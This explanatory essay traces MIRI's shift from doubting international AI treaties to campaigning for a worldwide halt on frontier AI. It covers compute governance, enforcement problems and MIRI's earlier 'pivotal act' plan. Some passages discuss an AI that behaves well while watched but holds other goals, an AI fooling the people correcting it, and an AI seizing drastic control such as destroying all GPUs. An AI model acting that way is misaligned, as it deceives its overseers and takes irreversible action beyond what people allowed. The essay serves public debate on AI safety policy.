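# MIRI's shift from doubting international coordination to advocating a halt on frontier AI

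## What is MIRI, and what would it mean to halt frontier AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from AI smarter than people. For most of its history, it did technical research on how to build such an AI safely. Since 2023, its main objective has been an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI now says on its About page that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development "altogether" until someone has solved what it calls the alignment problem.

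### Superintelligence and alignment

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with general abilities at about human level. MIRI's researchers expect the step from AGI to ASI to be short. MIRI's long public statement of its position, *The Problem* by Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, gives the example of the board game Go, where AI programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI's researchers also expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of improving AI.

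Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult partly because engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals into it. They write a learning algorithm, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's "weights", until the model's outputs score well on the training task. Nobody can reliably read the resulting goals off the weights. Bensinger and colleagues describe AIs as "grown", not designed. A model that behaves well in training may have acquired the intended goal, or some other goal for which good behaviour is useful while people are watching. Tests on a system that lacks the power to take over cannot settle how it would act once it had that power, and a failure then might leave nobody to try again.

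MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon, which is far higher than most specialists' estimates. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give around 10% as a common expert view. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result from AI that can outperform humans at everything. They argue that 10% is already unacceptable, so the case for a halt does not depend on MIRI's higher estimate.

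### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's current chief executive, writes in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so building such an AI sooner would be better. Yudkowsky then looked into this and decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to what he called "the Friendly AI problem", which researchers now call alignment.

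From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly worked on building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and the web forum LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It believed that hardly anyone was thinking about extinction risks from technology, and that somebody had to bring together people who would.

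In 2013 the organisation took its present name and turned to mathematical research. It called this programme Agent Foundations and studied what it means for something to reason, choose and act. A standard model of an agent, for example, treats it as separate from its surroundings, with a fixed channel for perception and action. But an AI running on a computer is part of the world it reasons about and can change itself, so the standard model leaves out the cases that worry MIRI. MIRI hoped that clearer theory would eventually show what a safe design looks like.

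By 2017, after several years of rising investment and progress in the field, MIRI's leaders had come to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Theory alone looked too slow, so they started a second, more engineering-heavy programme, hired for it, and kept most of its results private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the programme's purpose most clearly. Nearly all current AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a different way to build capable AI, one that would let people understand how the AI worked and set its goals.

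In that same December 2020 update, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not say whether it failed because of how they had carried out the work, the theory underneath it or the difficulty of the subject. Part of the problem was that the work was slow. He described alignment as a field with a deadline, where it may be worth abandoning sound but slow research for something with a chance of finishing in time.

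The statement did not cover all of MIRI's work. The mathematical research continued, and although some staff left, others kept trying to rescue the 2017 work. MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million that year, more than ever before. But Soares did not think other people's approaches were doing any better, and MIRI's research leadership remained, in the update's words, "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" from anywhere in the field. The failure therefore left MIRI with no plan of its own and no one else's to join. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, later described a research push of "2020/2021" as the right bet that had produced essentially nothing. Those dates do not quite match the 2017 programme, so the remark may refer to the end of that programme or to whatever replaced it.

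### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Developers make them in training runs, the long computations in which a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train. The first was OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of those years, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip sustains half that rate in practice, one would take about 630 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 working together would take a little over three weeks.

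That arithmetic is why people who want to limit AI talk so much about hardware. Training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and both leave traces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large installations are detectable. The hardware is excludable, since a seller or a government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold. It is quantifiable, since one can count chips and operations. And a handful of firms dominate the key steps of the chip supply chain.

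The last of these properties may be the most useful to a regulator. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A few governments could in principle work through these few companies to track nearly every new chip that matters. This tracking would not cover chips already sold or improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. A limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective every year unless those improvements are limited too, so MIRI's proposal also covers some kinds of research.

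### What a halt would stop

MIRI uses "halt" to mean an indefinite, worldwide stop to work that advances AI toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars, on the view that AI with one narrow job does not pose the same danger. The halt has to be worldwide because, if MIRI is right about alignment, a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, and any country that didn't halt could still build one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American frontier in around six months.

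MIRI also uses the term "off switch" for the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later. This capacity consists of knowing where the chips are, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who gives the order. A government could build an off switch without having decided to use it. The name has caused confusion. MIRI's chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and that an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI development, according to openparliament.ca's record of his testimony. He added that the political will for strict limits did not yet exist.

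### AI governance as a field, about 2016 to 2022

Proposals of this kind belong to AI governance, which was barely a field when MIRI began its 2017 research push. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a lasting distinction between governance and AI safety. Safety covers the technical question of how people build AI, while governance covers the institutions, circumstances and incentives that surround building and using it. The two fields were never isolated from each other, and Dafoe's acknowledgements thank both MIRI's Soares and Yudkowsky.

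Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists several organisations founded in quick succession, including OpenAI in December 2015, the Partnership on AI and two university centres in the second half of 2016, and the AI Now Institute in November 2017. In January 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced principles for beneficial AI that several thousand researchers signed. By the end of the decade AI researchers had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a review of 61 studies, dates the surge in academic interest to 2018.

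Very little of this concerned superintelligence, and even less concerned binding law. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), discussion in Western democracies for most of the decade was about "soft law", meaning broad principles, ethical mandates and voluntary codes of conduct. Very few people worked on extreme risks. When Dafoe spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about his new Center for the Governance of AI, he counted "almost a dozen" people, and in his agenda he called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible".

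Even inside that group, people doubted that it was time to ask governments for anything specific. Carrick Flynn's influential September 2017 essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, argued that the basic questions were still too tangled to divide among researchers, and that much concrete policy work would have to wait until someone sorted them out. (The essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed".) Four years later, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grants at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing what to aim for with veterans of the subject. They had very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and it is hard to campaign for a halt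 without an answer to that question.

People in technical safety research tended to be more dismissive. A common argument was that nobody yet knew which policies would help, so pushing for any was premature. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that the AI safety community usually answered the idea of slowing AI down with "of course not" and dropped the subject, yet met enormous obstacles in alignment research with enthusiasm. This was her impression of a community she knew well, and she allowed that others might have had different experiences. As late as 22 December 2022, the date of her essay, she still had to argue that not building the dangerous machine was a basic idea that deserved at least a hearing.

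### The puzzle

MIRI was on the doubtful side of that argument. Bourgon writes in the update that the difficulties of enacting and enforcing a worldwide halt had seemed so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had "much more hope" in a solution based on alignment, despite so little technical progress. But in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that broad public communication and policy change were its new top priority.

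MIRI now wants governments to go well beyond what most people in AI policy have proposed. Others would license AI developers, pool the work in one joint international project, or have the United States race ahead while slowing its rivals. MIRI wants the leading powers to stop developing frontier AI, make everyone else stop, and let inspectors check that they have. It is no longer alone in this. Miotti (2026) makes a similar demand in the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. But few others who make this demand had believed for so long that governments would never agree to it.

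## Why did MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could stop dangerous AI?

MIRI's researchers had several reasons for doubting that governments could stop dangerous AI. They thought that states would not agree to a ban, that nobody could enforce one, and that a ban that held for a while would only postpone the danger. People around MIRI also worried that restricting AI, or warning about it too loudly, might speed up the race to build it. These four doubts are scattered across about fifteen years of chapters, papers, blog posts and online discussions, and MIRI never published them as a list. People who held one did not always hold the others.

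*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) briefly made an early version of this argument. It was responding to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had suggested in 2000 that the world regulate and restrict dangerous new technologies. The paper said that a well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and that the hope of such benefits, together with the competitive advantages of AI, "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". It said the institute's main approach had therefore been to promote AI with reliably benevolent motives.

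### States will not agree

Yudkowsky (2008) made his fullest early argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk according to how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, but can work despite a few holdouts. A local strategy needs only enough money, talent and will in one place to finish a particular task.

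He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes worked, given decades of effort and some luck, though he warned that history books record the movements that succeeded and leave out most of the others. He usually preferred local strategies, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than pushing through a global political change. In his scheme, speeding up a good technology takes a local strategy, while slowing down a bad one takes a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting a technology, he wrote, "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy".

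A halt on AI needs to be unanimous only if a single defector can make it fail. Yudkowsky thought this likely because he expected AI's intelligence to jump sharply. The first AI to pass some threshold might improve itself, acquire new technology within weeks and determine the future before anyone could respond. He argued that whether AI can do this is a fact of nature, like the speed of light, and that no legislature can change it. If AI can do this, a local strategy is also possible in theory, because someone would need to build a safe AI only once, provided they did it before anyone built an unsafe one. He called this the difficult local scenario and chose to work on it.

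This argument has a gap, because a halt that has to bind everyone does not necessarily need everyone's consent. Governments use export controls, inspections and threats, as well as persuasion, to keep most countries from building nuclear weapons. A few countries have built them anyway, and the world has survived, whereas on Yudkowsky's assumptions it would not survive one country building a superintelligence. Still, if a handful of powers could deny everyone else the means to build one, a halt would need only those powers to agree, which in Yudkowsky's terms would make it difficult rather than impossible.

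In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote two pieces about why people fail to act on dangers they could have seen. "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with experiments in which smoke enters a room where students are filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students sitting among people who ignored the smoke mostly ignored it too, for fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, and he expected no event to make acting on AGI acceptable in the same way. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted a passage saying that people who wait for such an event will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

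In the essay, Yudkowsky urged people who wanted to put off safety research to start it. His argument applies less directly to governments, which employ people to watch for threats. But it gives a reason to expect that officials in different countries will not all become alarmed at the same time, which is roughly what a treaty needs. They may also become alarmed too late. The AI researchers Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to the public. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that human-level AGI might follow soon afterwards, while states take much longer to negotiate arms control treaties. In a 2022 essay, Soares also doubted that a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident, would change much.

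Yudkowsky's short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, is about problems that persist even though many people know about them. Sometimes the people in charge gain nothing by solving the problem, or cannot tell which of their advisers is right. In other cases, several groups would have to change their behaviour at the same time, and any group that changes first loses out. A race to build AI looks like the last kind. A company that stops alone falls behind, and the danger remains because its competitors carry on.

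By late 2021, Yudkowsky considered the question more or less settled. He had once written fiction about a world that stopped progress in computing and built its powerful computers only at one hidden base. In an online discussion, he said Earth was never going to do that. He thought humanity's problem was technical, given how much coordination was realistic to expect.

Many others shared his doubts. Grace's 2022 collection of objections to slowing AI included the claim that coordination would be absurdly ambitious, because nobody could convince even AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity. The historical record is more encouraging. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, an essay written with advanced AI in mind, points to a "surprising array of cases" in which people held back from a promising technology. Such cases weaken the general claim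 that states never give up something useful, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that might give its owner power over every rival.

### An agreement cannot be enforced

Suppose that the main powers did sign. They would then have to find out whether the others were cheating. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an outline of a paper on AI arms races, compared this with checking a nuclear treaty. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research needs only skilled people and computers. To verify a ban, they wrote, inspectors would need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines throughout every participating country. (Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.)

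This comparison made more sense in 2011 than it does now, because most people who worried about AGI then expected software to be the bottleneck. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected in 2010 that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". They thought there might be far more hardware than needed by the time somebody had that insight. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the figures behind such expectations. Estimates of the human brain's speed included about 10¹⁴ and about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer in November 2012 could perform 10¹⁶. The two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable, but on the lower estimate the machine already had about a hundred times the power of a brain and lacked only the right program. If so, a small group might build an AGI on ordinary equipment without leaving anything for inspectors to find.

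Modern AI turned out to need far more computing power for training than this picture suggested. The best supercomputer of 2012, running at its full speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second, would have needed more than 30 years to perform the roughly 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023. Training on that scale gives inspectors something to look for. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking inspection hopeless, though it does not settle whether inspection would work.

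Other enforcement problems do not depend on the size of a training run. Software is easy to copy, so once someone has published or stolen a finished model, no government can gather up all the copies. The same is true of a published algorithm.

A ban would also be hard to define. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that every attempt to draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI had failed. An inspector with access to every computer in a country might still not know which programs broke the rules. A treaty can avoid this problem by limiting something countable, such as chips or training operations. But these are proxies for the danger, and the treaty has to be revised whenever the relation between the proxies and the danger changes.

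People outside MIRI still make this argument. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objected to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability that countries use throughout their economies. The institute also expects countries to cheat, citing Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It argues that China knows it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up.

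Punishment may be the hardest part of the problem. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect sanctions, and fear of them helps deter cheating. Shulman and Armstrong noticed that this might fail with AI. If a secret project set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, the cheating state might become strong enough to ignore any sanctions. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the project before it succeeded, whereas many other treaties could work even if inspectors found most cheats a year or two late.

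### A ban only delays the danger

Even a ban that states sign and enforce might work only for a limited time. The clearest statement of this doubt is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. He explains in the fourth item why the world cannot just "decide not to build AGI".

Yudkowsky argued that even if the leading developer became able to build an AI that could destroy the world, saw the danger, and refrained, others would gain the same ability. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, "are everywhere", and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He estimated that five other actors would have the capability two years later. Over time, actors with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power would gain it too, and some of them would not see the danger. He observed that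 people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were already running some of the large laboratories, and gave Facebook's as his example.

The number of actors matters because every one of them has to refrain from building dangerous AI. If each has a 5% chance of going ahead in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five actors and 92% with fifty.

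Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors refrain together, this "just delays this time limit." He wrote that the limit would go away only if progress in both computer hardware and software came to a "complete" and "severe" halt across the whole Earth.

Some invented figures show why he asked for both. Suppose the first dangerous AI would cost $10 billion to train, the price of computing halves every two years, and better algorithms halve the computing needed every year. After ten years, the cost would fall to about $300,000, which many people could raise. If governments froze hardware but let algorithms improve, it would fall to about $10 million. If they froze algorithms but let hardware improve, it would fall to about $300 million. Only a freeze on both would keep it at $10 billion. Even then, the governments and companies that have $10 billion would have to refrain from training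 the AI for as long as the halt lasts.

This makes the passage a weaker argument against a halt than it seems. Yudkowsky argued that agreements among the leading developers, or limits that ignore hardware or algorithms, would gain only a few years. He did not argue that a worldwide halt would fail. He assumed that nobody would carry one out, and argued instead that some developer would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal" act that stopped everyone else. A reader who thinks a worldwide halt is possible can use the passage as a description of what one would require.

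Delaying AI by a few years might also be worthwhile. Grace's list includes the complaint that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later", but that is true only if nothing useful happens in those years. Shulman and Armstrong thought it "very probable" that, given abundant time and a careful central effort, people could avoid the risks by giving up dangerous lines of development for safer ones.

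Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin*, but he still saw some value in more time. He wrote that alignment research has to succeed before somebody builds a dangerous AI, and on the first attempt that matters. He thought that either constraint alone would be a grave threat by historical standards. An unlimited halt would remove the deadline, but researchers would still have only one try. Yet he wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If this is the kind of knowledge researchers lack, a long delay gives them some chance of finding it.

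Another objection on Grace's list is that slowing down might make things worse, for example by causing a faster and less predictable burst of progress later. Some people also believed that researchers do their best safety work just before someone builds the dangerous system, so they should get close to it quickly and save their effort for the end. This plan depends on developers being willing to stop when they get close, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could count on.

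### Raising the alarm may speed up the race

Persuading a government that superintelligence is dangerous usually means persuading it that superintelligence is possible and very powerful. An official may believe in the power but dismiss the danger. Shulman and Armstrong's paper shows how attractive that power could be. They argued that a state only a few months ahead of its rivals might use an intelligence explosion to get many generations of technology ahead, and could then safely disarm countries that had nuclear weapons. A government that had never heard of this possibility would have no reason to start what they called an "AI Manhattan Project".

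Warnings also don't affect everyone equally. In a race, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, the powers that are most optimistic or most cavalier about the risks are more likely to take the lead. A warning that slows down only the cautious developers makes this worse. Restrictions might have the same effect. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several writers who worried that limits on AGI research in one country could encourage others to go faster, since they would still benefit from building it first. One of those writers, the economist James Miller, wrote that a country that took AGI seriously and saw that it was losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if it expected to lose most of its own population in the retaliation.

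OpenAI is the obvious test of this. Its founders in December 2015 included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both said publicly that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence. Within eight years it had trained GPT-4 and was leading a commercial race. This was uncomfortable for anyone who had spent the previous decade trying to get influential people to worry about AI. But it is one case, and nobody can say how fast the field would have moved without OpenAI. Google had already bought DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI, in 2014. The alarm also came without any proposal for governments to halt AI development. Musk and Altman responded in the way open to them as private individuals, by starting a laboratory.

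The fear also assumes that governments will believe that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that it would probably kill everyone. A government that believed both, even about its own AI, would gain nothing by winning the race. It would still be reluctant to stop alone, because a rival's AI would be just as deadly, so it should want everyone to stop. Alarm may well lead to a race if no agreement is on offer, but it could have the opposite effect if it reaches several governments at once, along with a workable agreement. Those conditions are hard to meet, and trying and failing could be worse than not trying. The fear is a stronger reason to campaign carefully than to never campaign.

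### Disagreement around MIRI

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote MIRI's 2010 paper, took arms control more seriously than that paper's one sentence on treaties suggests. His conference paper from the year before, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009), addressed people who expected AI regulation to fail because countries would compete with each other. Some of them cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof. Shulman examined how advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons, which matters because a failure to control nuclear weapons predicts a failure to control AI only if the two are alike.

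Some of the differences favour agreement. When one more country gets nuclear weapons, the danger to everyone else is limited, because deterrence has been fairly stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion anywhere would put every state at risk, either from an accident or from the military dominance of whoever controlled it. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of the 2009 paper, Shulman thought that such a destabilising technology might lead world leaders to cooperate more than usual. He also thought that early AI systems could help with inspection by searching surveillance data for signs of forbidden projects. In later work he suggested that a machine with full access to a country's secrets might act as an inspector, built so that it could report only treaty violations.

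Two years later Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate on AI. They did not expect an outright ban, because they saw the benefits of AI as too large and the danger as too distant. They thought a ban would take strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They were more hopeful about agreements to avert an arms race, make developers work more slowly and carefully, and share the benefits among the powers.

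They also had a good argument against relying too heavily on history. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed it only after the tests. Since the danger looked so small, nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of extinction. The episode therefore gives optimists and pessimists little evidence about what leaders would do if they faced that choice.

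Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey shows that by 2013 someone at MIRI could openly support regulation. Sotala was a MIRI researcher, and MIRI issued the 2013 version as a technical report before a physics journal published it. The survey covered most of the objections that Yudkowsky relied on. A single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe, and states had found it very difficult to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. Most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, so regulation seemed unlikely in the near future. Interest groups would lobby over any law, and AI researchers who thought the rules silly would follow only the letter of them.

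They were still "generally supportive of regulation", though they did not know which kind would work best. They wrote that countries had brought many technologies under international regulation, and that an AGI arms race was "one of the worst possible scenarios". They also doubted that research could be kept secret as easily as others claimed, because advanced research usually needs major investment and other countries might notice it. The most detailed proposal they found, by a writer named Wilson, was for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a line of research had become worrying enough that states must regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it. This proposal appeared in a MIRI report about a decade before MIRI began to campaign for a similar mechanism, an off switch.

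Despite its remark on treaties, MIRI's 2010 paper listed methods for international cooperation on AI and for avoiding an arms race among the research MIRI hoped other people would take up, and cited Shulman. MIRI described itself in the paper as too small to do all this work. Its doubts about treaties determined how it used its own few staff, but did not lead it to think that nobody should try.

### Which doubts are about politics and which about technology

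Whether states will agree and whether warnings speed up the race are political questions. The answers depend on what officials believe and what they expect of their rivals, both of which could change within a year or two even if AI itself stayed much the same. Enforcement depends mostly on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs, how many companies can make that hardware, and how well a country can hide it. These technological conditions can change without any politician changing their mind, as they did when training runs became enormous. The delay argument combines a technical claim, that the ability to build dangerous AI spreads as chips and algorithms improve, with a political guess that no one will stop both kinds of progress.

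These are different kinds of claim, so some can turn out false while others stay true. If the American and Chinese governments became convinced that superintelligence would kill their own citizens, they might want a treaty but still have no way to check each other's data centres. Even a perfect method for tracking every AI chip in the world would go unused if neither government wanted a treaty.

In practice, though, answering one doubt can help answer another. Miller argued that if states can easily cheat in secret, most of them will, and a government that expects this has little reason to sign. Better inspection would then make an agreement more likely as well as easier to enforce. And if the countries that control the chip supply can withhold chips from everyone else, Yudkowsky's unanimous strategy requires only those countries to agree.

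Progress in algorithms is harder to limit by controlling chip factories and shipments, because a researcher can come up with an idea without either.

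## What did MIRI plan to do instead, and who objected?

MIRI wanted a small, careful group to build a limited AI it could trust, then use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI reasoned that if governments would never halt AI development, someone else would have to. Some of the sharpest critics of this plan agreed with MIRI about the danger of AI.

### From Friendly AI to a limited AI

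At first the institute planned to build friendly AI itself. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build it, and added, "'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes this under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai, a computer engineer, had been arguing against the institute's plan since 2004.

Yudkowsky's early design was an AI with enormous and lasting power that would look after humanity's long-term interests. One participant in the discussion recalls that MIRI deliberately switched plans around 2016, but isn't sure of the year. The new plan was an AI that would accept correction and do only enough science and engineering to make the world stable. People would solve the rest of the problem later, probably as "uploads" (computer emulations of human minds).

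People who knew MIRI well disagree about whether it still expected to build this more limited AI itself. One, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembers a more ordinary plan, which was to make progress on alignment, build a research field, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. But the same person says MIRI's aims may have been different during the four or five of those years when it kept its research confidential by default.

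### The 2017 plan

MIRI (2017) set out the newer plan in a fundraising post. MIRI's staff started from a good long-term future and worked backwards, asking how each thing they needed would most likely come about.

MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to settle humanity's long-term future would make catastrophic mistakes, so people would first need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve the harder parts of alignment. That period could begin only after somebody ended the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected this to take a powerful new technology, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. Developers would therefore have to use an early AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the acute risk period.

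MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI", a phrase it later clarified in a note. MIRI meant that developers should work as hard as they could on alignment and give the system as few abilities as possible, because every extra ability would make alignment harder.

The project would need a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. It would also have to be "operationally adequate", meaning that it could keep its work secret, had trustworthy leaders and enough money, served the common good, and put alignment first. Its developers would have to be able to explain what all of their system's important computation was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all of these conditions. It planned to research kinds of AI that people could understand and align, and hoped to share this research with the leading developers.

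MIRI described this chain as the most plausible explanation if things turned out well, not as a prediction that all of it would happen. The steps do not include a treaty, though MIRI said in a footnote that the world should also put some resources into other, less likely paths to a good outcome.

In 2017, Yudkowsky drafted a longer account of what makes a project adequate, but MIRI didn't release it until May 2022, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). In the comments, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained that the staff had repeatedly failed to write a revised version they were happy with. Before the release, anyone outside MIRI who wanted to dispute these conditions had little more than the fundraiser's short list to work from.

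### Why the act had to be so large

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that building a safe but weak AI wouldn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that whoever had AGI first would have to use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI.

His usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", which he used to show roughly how much power such an act would take. He did not advocate it, since nanomachines that hunted for chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to align. Every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of respectable opinion, so he chose an example that he could say he did not support.

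Many people hoped that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform some weaker act. Yudkowsky argued that no such act exists. If people already knew how to stop every other developer, they could do it without AI. They don't know how, partly because the other developers are about as capable as they are. They would need an AI that could do things they could not work out, and such an AI would be strong enough to be dangerous.

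It would also be hard to check. In an online chat in September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, some participants suggested that people could approve each of the AI's outputs before using it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can look at a DNA sequence designed by a superhuman AI and reliably tell what the resulting proteins will do.

In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AGI that could perform the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought existing techniques were not on course to achieve even that.

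Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that a limited AI would be easier to align than an ambitious one. In the comments on *Six Dimensions*, she gave the example of putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. This task may be very hard to define, because "undesirable" covers much of what people care about. By contrast, she expected "what this agent wants" to have a fairly short mathematical description, so it might be simpler to build an AI that works out what people want and does it. Yudkowsky replied that this would be much more difficult, because humans don't have a tidy set of goals for an AI to extract, and a very intelligent AI could fool the people who were supposed to correct its guesses. The 2017 plan depended on Yudkowsky being right, which remains unproven because nobody has built an aligned AGI of either kind.

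### A pivotal act or a treaty

A pivotal act and a treaty are both ways to get a world in which nobody builds a dangerous AI. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post describes an international ban as a pivotal act. Another replies that MIRI did not see it that way at the time. The second participant had once suggested to people at MIRI that they use AI to make billions of dollars. The people at MIRI answered that a pivotal act had to be much bigger, and they thought it would take an aligned AGI.

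Someone who expects governments to refuse a treaty will prefer a pivotal act, which requires an aligned AGI and a lead over everyone else, but nobody else's consent. A treaty needs the consent of powerful states but no progress on alignment for as long as it holds, so someone who has given up on alignment will prefer it.

A defender of MIRI's position described this trade-off in a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. If AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, the commenter wrote, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. In that case, the commenter would not want to reduce the chance of success to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters. On this view, the case for a treaty depends on alignment being hard.

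The effects of a pivotal act would also have to last. Dai objects that burning every GPU would not end the race, because everyone would start building new ones the next day. An AI that kept destroying them would in effect be enforcing a permanent ban on countries that had never agreed to it. Treaty inspectors would do much the same job, but with permission from at least the governments that had signed.

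### How MIRI lost hope in the plan

By the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky no longer saw how the plan could work. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He imagined DeepMind building AGI first and somebody else building it a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic, it might also hold back. Two years after that, Facebook's lab, hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would start to get it too. He thought aligning an AI powerful enough to stop them all would take longer than the time available.

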